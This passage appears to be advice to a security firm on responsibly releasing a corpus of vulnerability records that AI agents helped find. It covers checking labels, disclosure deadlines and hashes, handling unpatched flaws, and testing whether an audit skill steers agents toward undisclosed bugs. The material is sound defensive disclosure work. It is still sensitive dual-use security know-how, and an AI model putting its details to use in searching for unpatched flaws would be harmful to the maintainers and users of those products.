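The firm shouldn't hold back 940 useful records until it has dealt with the other 60, but it has to check the labels first. If 1 percent of them are wrong, the release will expose about nine unpatched flaws. Checking a random sample isn't enough, because even if all 100 records in a sample are correct, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent, or 28 records. The firm should run the proof of concept for every record against both the old version and the current one. If it works on the old version and fails on the current one, the label is probably right. If it fails on both, the test may be broken, and the record belongs with the unknowns.

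The firm should then ask a model, as the team Anthropic describes did, whether each fix is complete and whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the product. Attackers will ask the same questions as soon as they have the corpus. The firm should add any new flaws to the 40. For flaws patched in the last month, the record should contain no more than the public advisory. If a maintainer fixed the flaw without publishing an advisory, the firm should ask for one first, so that users have a reason to update.

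Each of the 40 unpatched flaws gets a separate report and deadline. The firm could use Anthropic's 30- and 45-day periods. If 25 of the flaws are in one small maintainer's software, the firm should agree on an order with the maintainer before sending all the reports. It can publish a hash of each full report immediately. It should give the public records new numbers, because a gap in the numbering between two records from the same vendor would suggest that the vendor's product has an unfixed flaw.

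If a deadline passes without a fix, the firm should usually publish the affected versions and a workaround, but not the exploit. Maintainers will stop taking its deadlines seriously if it always extends them. The invoice flaw is awkward because an attacker can learn what to try from even the description "customers can read each other's invoices". The firm should therefore work out a temporary measure, such as turning off invoice downloads, with the maintainer well before the deadline.

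Withholding the 20 flaws whose patch status is unknown loses little, since they are only 2 percent of the corpus. About 4 percent of the other flaws are unpatched. If the same rate applies to these 20, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one of them is unpatched. The true rate is probably higher, because a flaw's status is often unknown when the maintainer has stopped answering. If a product no longer has a maintainer, the firm should report the flaw to a coordinator and warn users to replace the product.

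The audit skill contains general instructions, but the firm wrote it after reading all 1,000 records, so it may point towards the unpatched flaws without naming them. A line such as "check whether exporting to PDF skips the permission check" could be enough to lead an agent to one. The firm can test for this by running several models, including open-weight ones, on the 40 affected products with and without the skill. If an agent finds 11 of the 40 flaws without the skill and 13 with it, the skill adds little and the firm can publish it. The 11 are more worrying, because attackers with the same model could find them today, and the firm should warn the maintainers of those products. If the agent finds 25 with the skill, the firm should either wait for the fixes or remove the instructions responsible and test again.

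The effect may be small with the strongest models. Anthropic found that long checklists tend to make frontier models worse at discovering flaws, and it published its own skills for threat modelling, scanning and triage. But EvoHunt's detailed playbook made weaker models better at discovering flaws, so testing only a frontier model could mislead the firm.

The traces should stay private for now. The firm knows least about this part, and reading thousands of pages of agent logs for undisclosed flaws would take longer than checking the whole corpus. Other researchers mainly need the scores, model versions and instructions, which the firm can publish. It can later give vetted researchers the traces for patched flaws, once it has removed passwords and addresses and reported every other real flaw the agent found.
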